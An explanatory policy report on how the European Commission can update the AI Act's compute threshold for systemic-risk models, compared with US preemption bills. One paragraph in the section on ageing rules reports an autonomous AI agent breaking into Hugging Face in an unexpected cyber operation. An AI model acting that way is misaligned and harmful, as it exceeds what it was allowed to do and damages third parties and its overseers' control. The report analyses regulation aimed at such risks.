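# How the EU AI Act Updates Its Rules for General-Purpose AI, Compared with Proposed US Federal Law

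## What the rules cover and why they can go out of date

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. One chapter covers the large models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, that underlie many of those systems. These models change faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act contains several updating mechanisms, which are provisions meant to keep a rule current, such as a power to amend it or a scheduled review. Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules for the most advanced of these models. Their bills also contain updating mechanisms and would override laws that several US states have passed.

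The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 with rules for uses of AI. The two bodies that adopt EU laws, the elected European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers, added the chapter on general-purpose AI models during negotiations, according to the Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission alone enforces the chapter, through its AI Office. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

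### The models, and how the law measures them

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* essentially defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and serve as a component in many products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before bringing them to market. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops the model (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider based in California has the same duties as one based in Paris.

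The definition contains no number, which makes it hard for a company to tell whether it is covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some models qualify without meeting these criteria, and others meet them but don't qualify. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

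A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. For many language models the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under the rule of thumb. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure that matters most in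 the Act.

Providers can also calculate the number of operations from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they use compute as a stand-in because capability is hard to establish in advance. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model's full range of abilities may only become clear once people are using it. Compute is a single number that combines the size of the model with the amount of data, and developers know it roughly before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

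The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy", and the recital says the initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The counting rules add another weakness. They include the compute used to generate artificial training examples, even examples the developer discards. But when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation, the compute that went into the large model does not count. A distilled model can therefore gain a good part of a stronger model's ability while its official compute figure stays low.

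### Two tiers of duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the basic duties of every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

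The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. In the Act this means risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market (through the model's reach, or through harm to things like public health and security) and can spread at scale. The open-source exemption does not apply here. The extra duties, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*, are to:

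- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model can enter this tier in two ways. The usual way is to have "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, and a provider who disagrees must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a specific model as belonging to the tier, whatever its training compute.

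The upper tier is defined relative to the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the best models improve. The guidelines state that the Commission does not read it as a fixed level. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission uses its power to amend it. A European Commission question-and-answer page explains that the figure was chosen to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. How well it still captures them is an empirical question whose answer can change from year to year.

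The duties in both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, though it could already decide which models belonged in the upper tier. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

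### Preemption and the American bargain

US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, ahead of the federal government. California, New York and Illinois each require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits.

Congress can displace such laws, which is called preemption, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption from a federal law's purpose. What states may still do depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which bars them from going further, or a floor, which does not. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor: states may not set weaker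 pollution standards than the federal ones, but they may set stricter ones, and they have.

Three proposals in Congress would set national rules for frontier AI in place of state laws. The Great American AI Act draft, which two House members published in June 2026, combines federal duties for frontier developers with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. Its sponsors want uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state ones, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft goes further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

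Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a decent case in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that this trade would make the rules easier to update. State laws also go out of date, and some provide few ways to update them. California's law requires so little that xAI complies by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits. Under the House draft, the US Department of Commerce could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and change it later by regulation.

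A federal ceiling becomes a problem if nobody in Washington updates it. Suppose a federal law lists the incidents developers must report, and two years later models cause a kind of harm that isn't on the list. If the law were a floor, California could add that harm the next spring. If it were a ceiling that covered incident reporting, California couldn't, and the list would stay the same until Congress, or a federal agency it had authorized, amended it. The outdated federal standard would then be the strictest rule any state could apply. The country would also lose a source of new ideas, since states have been trying different approaches, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

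This is why Bullock opposes the House draft as written, despite calling its federal framework the best yet proposed. Bullock cares less about existing state laws than about the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be larger and harder to deny. Bullock fears that Congress would lock in an inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely". That seems too strong for a clause that expires after three years unless Congress renews it, though three years is a long time in this field. Bullock would accept what the essay calls one-to-one preemption, in which states give up only the kinds of rules that the federal law replaces.

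### Two ways of ageing

A rule about AI models can go out of date because its threshold covers models it shouldn't or misses ones it should cover. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, described both problems to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Many models are probably above the EU's threshold by now, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also shown that a developer can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold.

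A rule can also go out of date because its duties no longer fit the risks, even when they apply to the right companies. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares reported it as the first known case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The AI Act's upper tier requires providers to report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specifically require them to be able to shut a model down, a requirement US lawmakers were proposing at the time. The Commission could perhaps read such a requirement into the duty to reduce risks. Broad wording goes out of date slowly for this reason, but it leaves providers unsure what they have to do.

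These problems need different repairs. Moving the threshold to 10^26 would not add a shutdown requirement, and a shutdown requirement would do nothing about a capable model that sits below the threshold. An updating mechanism may be good for one and useless for the other, so it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. Who may act? It might be the Commission, a US agency or only the legislature, and someone else may hold a veto.
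2. In which direction? Some powers can only tighten a rule or only loosen it, and some can do either.
3. By when? A fixed date is easier to hold an official to than a duty to act "when necessary".
4. What happens if nobody acts? Usually the old rule stays in force. With a sunset clause, which Duke University (2022) defines as automatic repeal of a section or a whole law, the rule disappears instead. If the part that disappears is a preemption clause, the states get their powers back without anyone in Congress casting a vote.

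## How the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to change the threshold. Under the current text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act, but neither has to vote for it. An ordinary amendment to the Act must be passed by both.

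### A duty with no date

The word "shall" means the Commission must change the thresholds when a change is "necessary", but the Act leaves that judgement to the Commission. A change can be necessary only to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, so the Commission would still need a technical justification if it wanted a higher figure simply to spare companies paperwork.

Article 51(3) sets no deadline for changing the threshold and no schedule for reviewing it. EU legislators do sometimes set deadlines for delegated acts. The Digital Omnibus, for example, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on high-risk AI systems that product-safety laws already cover. It also allows, but does not require, the Commission to update a list of types of AI system (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the official text). Article 51(3)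 does require the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission decides when that duty applies. The Omnibus left Article 51 unchanged.

The legislators seem to have expected the threshold to change, because in recital 111 they called for changes to it without adding "when necessary". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no enforceable duty by itself. The Commission also expects the threshold to change. Its spokesperson, Regnier, repeated the recital almost word for word to Pinsent Masons in 2025.

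Under the recital, any new figure or test should also be a strong predictor of how general and capable a model is and of its systemic risk. It may take into account how the provider will market the model and how many people may use it. The AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society on any changes.

### Up, down or something other than compute

The Commission may raise or lower the threshold. The legislators named two developments as reasons for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and these can justify opposite changes. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a 2024 model that took 10^25 FLOP with only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. A threshold meant to keep covering models of that ability would have to fall to a quarter of its old value. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP affordable for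 many more companies while the leading developers move on to larger training runs, so a threshold meant to cover only the leaders would have to rise.

The words "state of the art" support the second aim, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The recital's focus on systemic risk supports the first, since a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out. The Commission could probably defend either raising or lowering the threshold if it had the evidence.

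The Commission's power covers the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 lists the two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The mention of paragraph 1 might be left over from an earlier draft, or it might allow the Commission to decide how capable a model has to be. It seems safer to read the power as covering only the number, because high-impact capabilities are defined in Article 3, which the Commission cannot change by delegated act.

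The Commission's power to supplement benchmarks and indicators may matter more than its power to change the compute threshold. For example, the Commission might presume that any model scoring close to the best one on a named set of tests belongs in the upper tier. This would cover a capable distilled model with a low official compute figure, which no plausible change to the threshold would do.

### What the EU treaty allows

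Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, limits the powers that legislators may delegate to the Commission. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), a law that delegates power must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Delegated acts may affect only "non-essential elements" of the law. They must also have general application, so the Commission couldn't use one to put a single named model in the upper tier, though it can do so through its separate power of designation.

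The treaty does not define "essential". In the leading case, from 2012, the EU's Court of Justice struck down rules on the surveillance of sea borders. The Court held that legislators cannot delegate provisions that require political choices, meaning choices that involve weighing conflicting interests.

This test could be used to challenge almost any regulatory threshold, because moving a threshold benefits some people at the expense of others. Repasi (2022), in *The ‘Taxonomy Delegated Act’*, used it against a delegated act that classed some nuclear and gas power as environmentally sustainable for investors. Repasi, a law professor and member of the European Parliament who had voted to block the act, argued that opinion on nuclear power varies so widely across the EU that only the legislators could make the choice.

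Austria made a similar argument before the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, and lost on 10 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). The law firm Linklaters reported that the judges rejected the claim that a choice becomes essential because it is political and controversial. The legislators had written a technologically neutral law that explicitly excluded only power from solid fossil fuels. Proskauer, another law firm, reads the judgment as treating the technical criteria in such a scheme as non-essential.

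If that reasoning holds, a challenge to a new compute threshold would be weak. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release some companies from safety duties, and reasonable people would disagree about it. But the legislators explicitly allowed the Commission to change the threshold and gave examples of developments that would justify doing so, which is more explicit backing than the nuclear and gas decision had.

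### Could a capability test replace compute?

The Commission could probably also lawfully add a capability test alongside the compute threshold. The underlying condition for the upper tier is that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is supposed to assess with tools that include benchmarks. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. A delegated act that named the benchmarks and scores would add detail to a condition the legislators chose.

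Dropping compute altogether is riskier. In EU law, amending a law means changing its text, while supplementing it means adding detail around the text. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks. Deleting the compute presumption fits neither power well, and under the recital, benchmarks supplement the threshold rather than replace it. A court could annul such an act for exceeding the Commission's power, without deciding whether the compute presumption is essential.

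The Commission might try to get the same result indirectly, by raising the figure to something like 10^30 FLOP and relying entirely on benchmarks. This would formally amend a threshold, but if no model came anywhere near the new figure, it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the threshold reflect the state of the art.

The choice of test also matters. Dyson, the vacuum-cleaner maker, challenged a delegated act under which manufacturers measured energy consumption with an empty dust container. The Court of Justice held that the legislators' requirement that labels reflect consumption while the machine is in use was essential, and that the Commission could not depart from it through its choice of testing method. By analogy, a test for the upper tier would have to measure how a model compares with the most advanced ones, so scores on a convenient but unrelated test would not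 be enough.

The Commission can probably act by itself to create a system that combines compute and capability. If the system had no compute figure, asking Parliament and the Council for a new law would be much safer.

### From first draft to entry into force

The European Commission's text of *Article 97* sets out a single procedure for all the delegated powers in the Act. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, who advise but have no veto. A 2016 agreement on law-making between the Commission, Parliament and the Council sets out the details. The three institutions were still applying it in 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementation of the Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2025).

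The Commission's proposal for that agreement, in *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2015), required officials to tell the experts how they would take the experts' views into account. If the content of the draft changed afterwards, officials had to let the experts react to the new version. Under this rule, the Commission could not show the experts a draft with 10^26 and then adopt 5 × 10^25 without consulting them again.

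Public consultation was optional under the same text. In practice, the Commission usually posts draft delegated acts online for four weeks of public comment. It also takes comments on other AI Act measures. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, submitted *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) in response to draft rules on how the AI Office conducts enforcement cases.

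As soon as the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The usual period for delegated acts is two months, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*. If both bodies tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner. Some other EU laws have an emergency procedure that lets an act apply at once while Parliament and the Council examine it. Article 97 has none, so even an urgent cut in the threshold would have to wait for their review.

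A veto takes a large majority. In Parliament the objectors need a majority of all members, not just of those voting, which is 361 when all 720 seats are filled. Every absence and abstention therefore helps the Commission. The attempt to block the nuclear and gas act failed in July 2022 at this stage, as Repasi recounts, although the responsible committees had backed it. (The figure then was 353, because Parliament was smaller.)

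The Council needs a qualified majority to object to a delegated act. The stricter version of that rule applies because the Council would not be voting on a Commission proposal. The objecting governments must make up at least 72% of the member states (20 of the 27) and represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Eight governments can therefore prevent the Council from blocking a delegated act, even if the other 19 object.

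Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act, but they cannot amend it or accept only part of it. Repasi sees this as a reason to keep political choices out of delegated acts. Suppose the Commission put a new threshold of 10^26 and a good capability test into the same act. Members of Parliament who liked the test but thought the threshold too high would have to accept or reject both. If they rejected the act, they could only hope that the Commission came back with a better one. By late 2020, about eleven years after the current system began, Parliament and the Council had used their vetoes only 15 times in total.

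Here is how the timing might work if the AI Office had a first draft ready on 11 January 2027. The dates are hypothetical.

| Step | Date | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|
| First draft ready | 11 January 2027 | Assumption |
| National experts meet | 1 February | Estimate; the consultation is compulsory but has no time limit |
| Public comments | 8 February to 8 March | Usual Commission practice of four weeks |
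| Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council | 15 April | Estimate for adoption; notification must follow at once |
| Period for objections ends | 15 July | Legal limit of three months |
| Publication in the EU's Official Journal | 29 July | Estimate |
| Entry into force | 18 August 2027 | Treaty default of 20 days after publication, unless the act sets another date |

This comes to a little over seven months. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, it would end on 15 October and the act would enter into force around 18 November, ten months after the first draft. If both bodies said by mid-May that they would not object, the new threshold could apply in June.

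The time estimates for the steps before adoption are somewhat optimistic. They leave officials only five weeks between the end of public comments and adoption to revise the draft, consult the national experts again if necessary, and complete the Commission's internal approval and translation.

The table also leaves out the work before the first draft, which might take longer than all the later steps combined. The AI Office would have to find out how much training compute current models used and what they can do, and consult the outside experts mentioned in the recital. This work has no time limit. The Commission would also be choosing a figure for the models of late 2027 based on evidence mostly from 2026, so it would do well to allow for some progress beyond the models it had studied.

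A member state could still challenge the change in court afterwards. Austria brought its case against the nuclear and gas act in 2022 and got its judgment in September 2025. An EU measure normally stays in force during such a case, so companies would have to follow the new threshold for years without knowing whether the court would annul it.

### How long the power lasts

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, under Article 97 as the Digital Omnibus amended it. The Omnibus created two further delegated powers with their own five-year period, starting on 27 July 2026, but it did not restart the clock for the threshold. The important dates (give or take a day, depending on how one counts) are:

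- **1 November 2028:** the Commission must have written a report on the delegation of power, nine months before the period ends.
- **1 May 2029:** Parliament and the Council must have stated any opposition to a renewal, three months before the end.
- **1 August 2029:** the first period ends. If neither body has opposed renewal, a second period begins automatically and runs until 1 August 2034.

The report is the only duty with a deadline that Article 97 attaches to the power to change the threshold, and it may contain little of substance. It must cover the delegation of power, but Article 97 does not require the Commission to assess whether 10^25 is still the right number, even though the figure will be more than four years old by November 2028. Arguably, the Commission could just list the delegated acts adopted so far, or state that there were none. Still, the report would come out at least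 six months before the deadline for opposing renewal, so members of Parliament who were unhappy with the Commission's record would have an opportunity to ask about it.

The power renews automatically, so it is unlikely to lapse by accident. Someone in Parliament or the Council would have to organise opposition in time to stop the renewal. Without automatic renewal, the Commission's ability to update the threshold would end in 2029 unless both bodies passed an extension.

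Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, with the same majorities that a veto requires. They can do so even before the Commission presents a delegated act, as the Council of the European Union explains. A revocation takes effect the day after its publication, or on a later date set in the decision. As of late 2020, neither body had ever revoked a delegation under any EU law.

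Revoking the power would not undo a change the Commission had already made, because delegated acts in force remain valid. For example, the Commission might raise the threshold to 10^26 in August 2027, and the Parliament elected in 2029 might think this a mistake. If Parliament revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and the Commission could no longer lower it quickly by delegated act. Going back to 10^25 would take a new law, which as a rule only the Commission can propose.

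Parliament and the Council also cannot use these controls to make the Commission change the threshold. They can veto an act, oppose renewal of the Commission's power or revoke that power, but each of these leaves the current threshold in place.

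## Whether the threshold should move, and what the Commission has done

In December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, the figure the legislators had agreed on three years earlier. France, Germany, the technology industry and several researchers had asked the Commission to revise it. The largest models now take far more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers also keep finding ways to build capable models with less, which is a reason to lower it.

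### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, lists 33 that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest of which are from mid-2025. It also found 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be, so the total at that time could have been as high as 55.

Few of these figures come from the developers. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no number for eight of the speculative ones. When a company has published too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models are within 20% of the threshold, so even a modest error could change which side they fall on.

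Totals quoted elsewhere differ, at least partly because they were taken on different dates. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports around 20 models in Epoch AI's data, consulted on 30 December 2024. Totals also depend on the counting method. Epoch AI, for example, counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once, however many fine-tuned versions people have released.

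The number must be higher by now, but forecasts from 2025 don't narrow it down much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), projected totals for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to simulate future releases and projects 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

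### How fast a fixed threshold falls behind

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the number of years they take to grow tenfold is

t = log 10 / log g

A fixed threshold falls behind the training compute of the largest models by another factor of ten roughly every year and a half (20 months if compute grows fourfold a year, 17 months if it grows fivefold).

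When the legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was trained with about five times the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, was trained with about 46 times the threshold. If the trend has continued since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 use between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP, several hundred times the threshold. This is only an extrapolation, because the leading companies rarely publish their figures.

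By July 2024, xAI had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one data centre in Memphis. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, a cluster of that size passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the thresholds.

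### Capable models below the line

A developer who stays just under 10^25 FLOP can build a much better model today than in 2023, partly because training methods have improved. Erben and colleagues cite a standard set of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% with fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. Small models that do well on one test tend to be less flexible elsewhere, so this example probably overstates the general gain.

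Nobody knows the general gain very precisely, because the experiments to measure it at the frontier are too expensive. Erben and colleagues think training compute is still growing faster than algorithms are improving. If so, the compute needed for a given ability falls by less than a factor of four or five each year.

Developers can also save training compute in more specific ways. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much:

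| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation | Up to 10-fold |
| Enlarging a small trained model and training it further | 20% to 76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at run time | About 100-fold |
| Using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute at run time, for maths and coding | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

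These numbers are rough because they come from experiments other researchers designed for other purposes. But a tenfold saving from distillation is as large as the step from 10^25 to 10^26.

The threshold doesn't count run-time compute, which is what a model uses to answer a question, for instance by reasoning at length or trying many answers. A user has to pay for it with every question, which limits how many people can use a model this way. More people can do so as models get cheaper to run.

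A lower price for running a model is poor evidence of how much compute its training took, because cheaper chips and competition also lower prices. A developer can even make a model cheaper to run by using more training compute, because a small model trained for longer can match a bigger one.

### How fine-tuning counts

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after pre-training, its main training run. When a provider fine-tunes its own model, the Commission adds that compute to the model's total. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, even after release. A model can therefore cross the threshold when it is already on the market, so a provider whose model starts below the threshold has to keep counting compute.

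*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the JRC study, proposed counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so Heim and Koessler thought including it made little difference. Developers also fine-tune models many times, which makes recounting the compute each time impractical.

A year later Heim co-wrote the JRC study, which recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and this training improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. The Commission's broad definition seems right because the share of compute used after the main run could keep growing.

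The rule is much looser when another company does the fine-tuning. That company becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper tier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

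The cut-off is relative, so it rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^25 without becoming a provider. It could add 3 × 10^26 to a model of 10^27 and still have none of a provider's duties, even though the addition alone is thirty times the threshold for the upper tier. Few companies could pay for that today, but smaller amounts matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos found a measurable improvement once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, and they advised US regulators to start counting fine-tuning compute at 15%.

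The JRC study's counting rules would leave another gap. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 instead of 10^26. They admit that a developer could use this to hide compute, though they saw no evidence that it would become common.

All of this also depends on companies reporting honestly. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

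### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The JRC published their study, but neither the JRC nor the Commission has adopted the recommendation. The researchers argue that the Commission should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because it identifies the leading models well but is a poor way to track a constant level of ability. The present threshold also covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and checking them takes up officials' time.

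Epoch AI's list allows a rough test of what different thresholds would have done in mid-2025:

| Threshold | Listed models with an estimate at or above it | Listed models without an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 | 8, all probably above |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP (a tenth of the largest known run) | 6 | 8, some possibly above |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 8, some possibly above |

The two models at the bottom are Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. A threshold of 10^26 would thus have covered between two and ten of the listed models, which is at or below the low end of what Erben and colleagues wanted. It would also have excluded both models from the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France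 and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

The recommended figure is now also out of date. The JRC's experts finished their work in June 2025, and at the usual growth rate, the compute used in the largest training runs increases eight- to elevenfold in eighteen months. A threshold with the same coverage in December 2026 would therefore be about 10^27.

The argument about officials' time is weaker than it looks, because the Act makes providers evaluate their own models and officials can choose which ones to examine closely. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is right, there will be three to nine models for each of those staff by the end of 2028. But reading reports and checking the most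 worrying models takes far fewer people than testing every model from scratch.

### Keeping or lowering it

The best argument for keeping 10^25 is that the Commission can correct a threshold that is too low more easily than one that is too high. A provider above the threshold can submit benchmark results and other evidence that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below it and designate that model itself. Heim and Koessler similarly see compute as an initial filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely.

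An exemption from the upper-tier duties is hard to get. A provider has to carry out those duties while the Commission considers its request, and the Commission won't accept the argument that the provider has already reduced the risks. The Act also describes these exemptions as exceptional, which would be a problem if dozens of ageing models deserved one.

Lowering the threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because it would then cover many old models whose developers used compute inefficiently. The Commission might then need an extra condition, such as a cut-off based on when the developer built the model.

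They also expect society to adapt, so an ability that was dangerous in 2023 may be less so once people have built defences. That is a fair reason not to keep lowering the threshold forever, but it holds only if somebody builds those defences.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to relying on compute at all, because a small model deeply integrated into critical infrastructure could do more damage than a huge one with little role in society. They also doubt that harms such as large-scale discrimination come only from the most advanced models. A lower threshold would cover more of the models they worry about, but it wouldn't single them out, because compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

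### Benchmarks and automatic formulas

Benchmarks could catch the distilled models that a compute threshold misses. Their main weakness is that developers can't run them until a model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore consider capability tests unsuitable as an initial filter, but useful in addition to compute.

Tests also go out of date quickly as models reach the top scores. For this reason, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to keep compute as the measure for now and make a capability test optional. A standard that compared models with the best one would be less affected, because the Commission could switch to harder tests without changing the principle. But each switch might need a new delegated act, unless the Commission found a lawful way to leave the choice of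 tests to guidance.

The threshold could also update automatically. Erben and colleagues describe a formula that would set it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Officials could not delay updates, because updates would no longer require a decision. Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula, as Ansari notes, so the Commission would have to write one into a delegated act. Someone might challenge this in court, since later changes would take effect without giving Parliament and the Council a chance to object.

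The formula has practical problems too. One company's very large training run would move the threshold for every company, and companies could time their announcements to influence it. Using the overall trend instead of the single largest run would make the threshold steadier. Either way, it would keep rising as long as training runs grew, even if better algorithms were making smaller models dangerous.

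The Commission is better placed than outsiders to apply such a formula, because providers above the threshold must tell it their training compute to two significant figures. But the public might be unable to check the result, because companies regard many of the underlying details as trade secrets.

The strongest option is probably to combine a higher compute threshold with a presumption based on benchmarks. The higher threshold would exclude models that were large only by 2023 standards. The benchmarks would cover efficient models that fall below the threshold but perform about as well as the leading ones. If the Commission only raised the threshold, it would have to find and designate those efficient models one at a time.

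### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has studied the threshold but has not changed it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts with the AI Office, according to the European Commission (2025), which presented their six studies that October. Besides training compute, the experts looked at capability tests and at how many people a model reaches.

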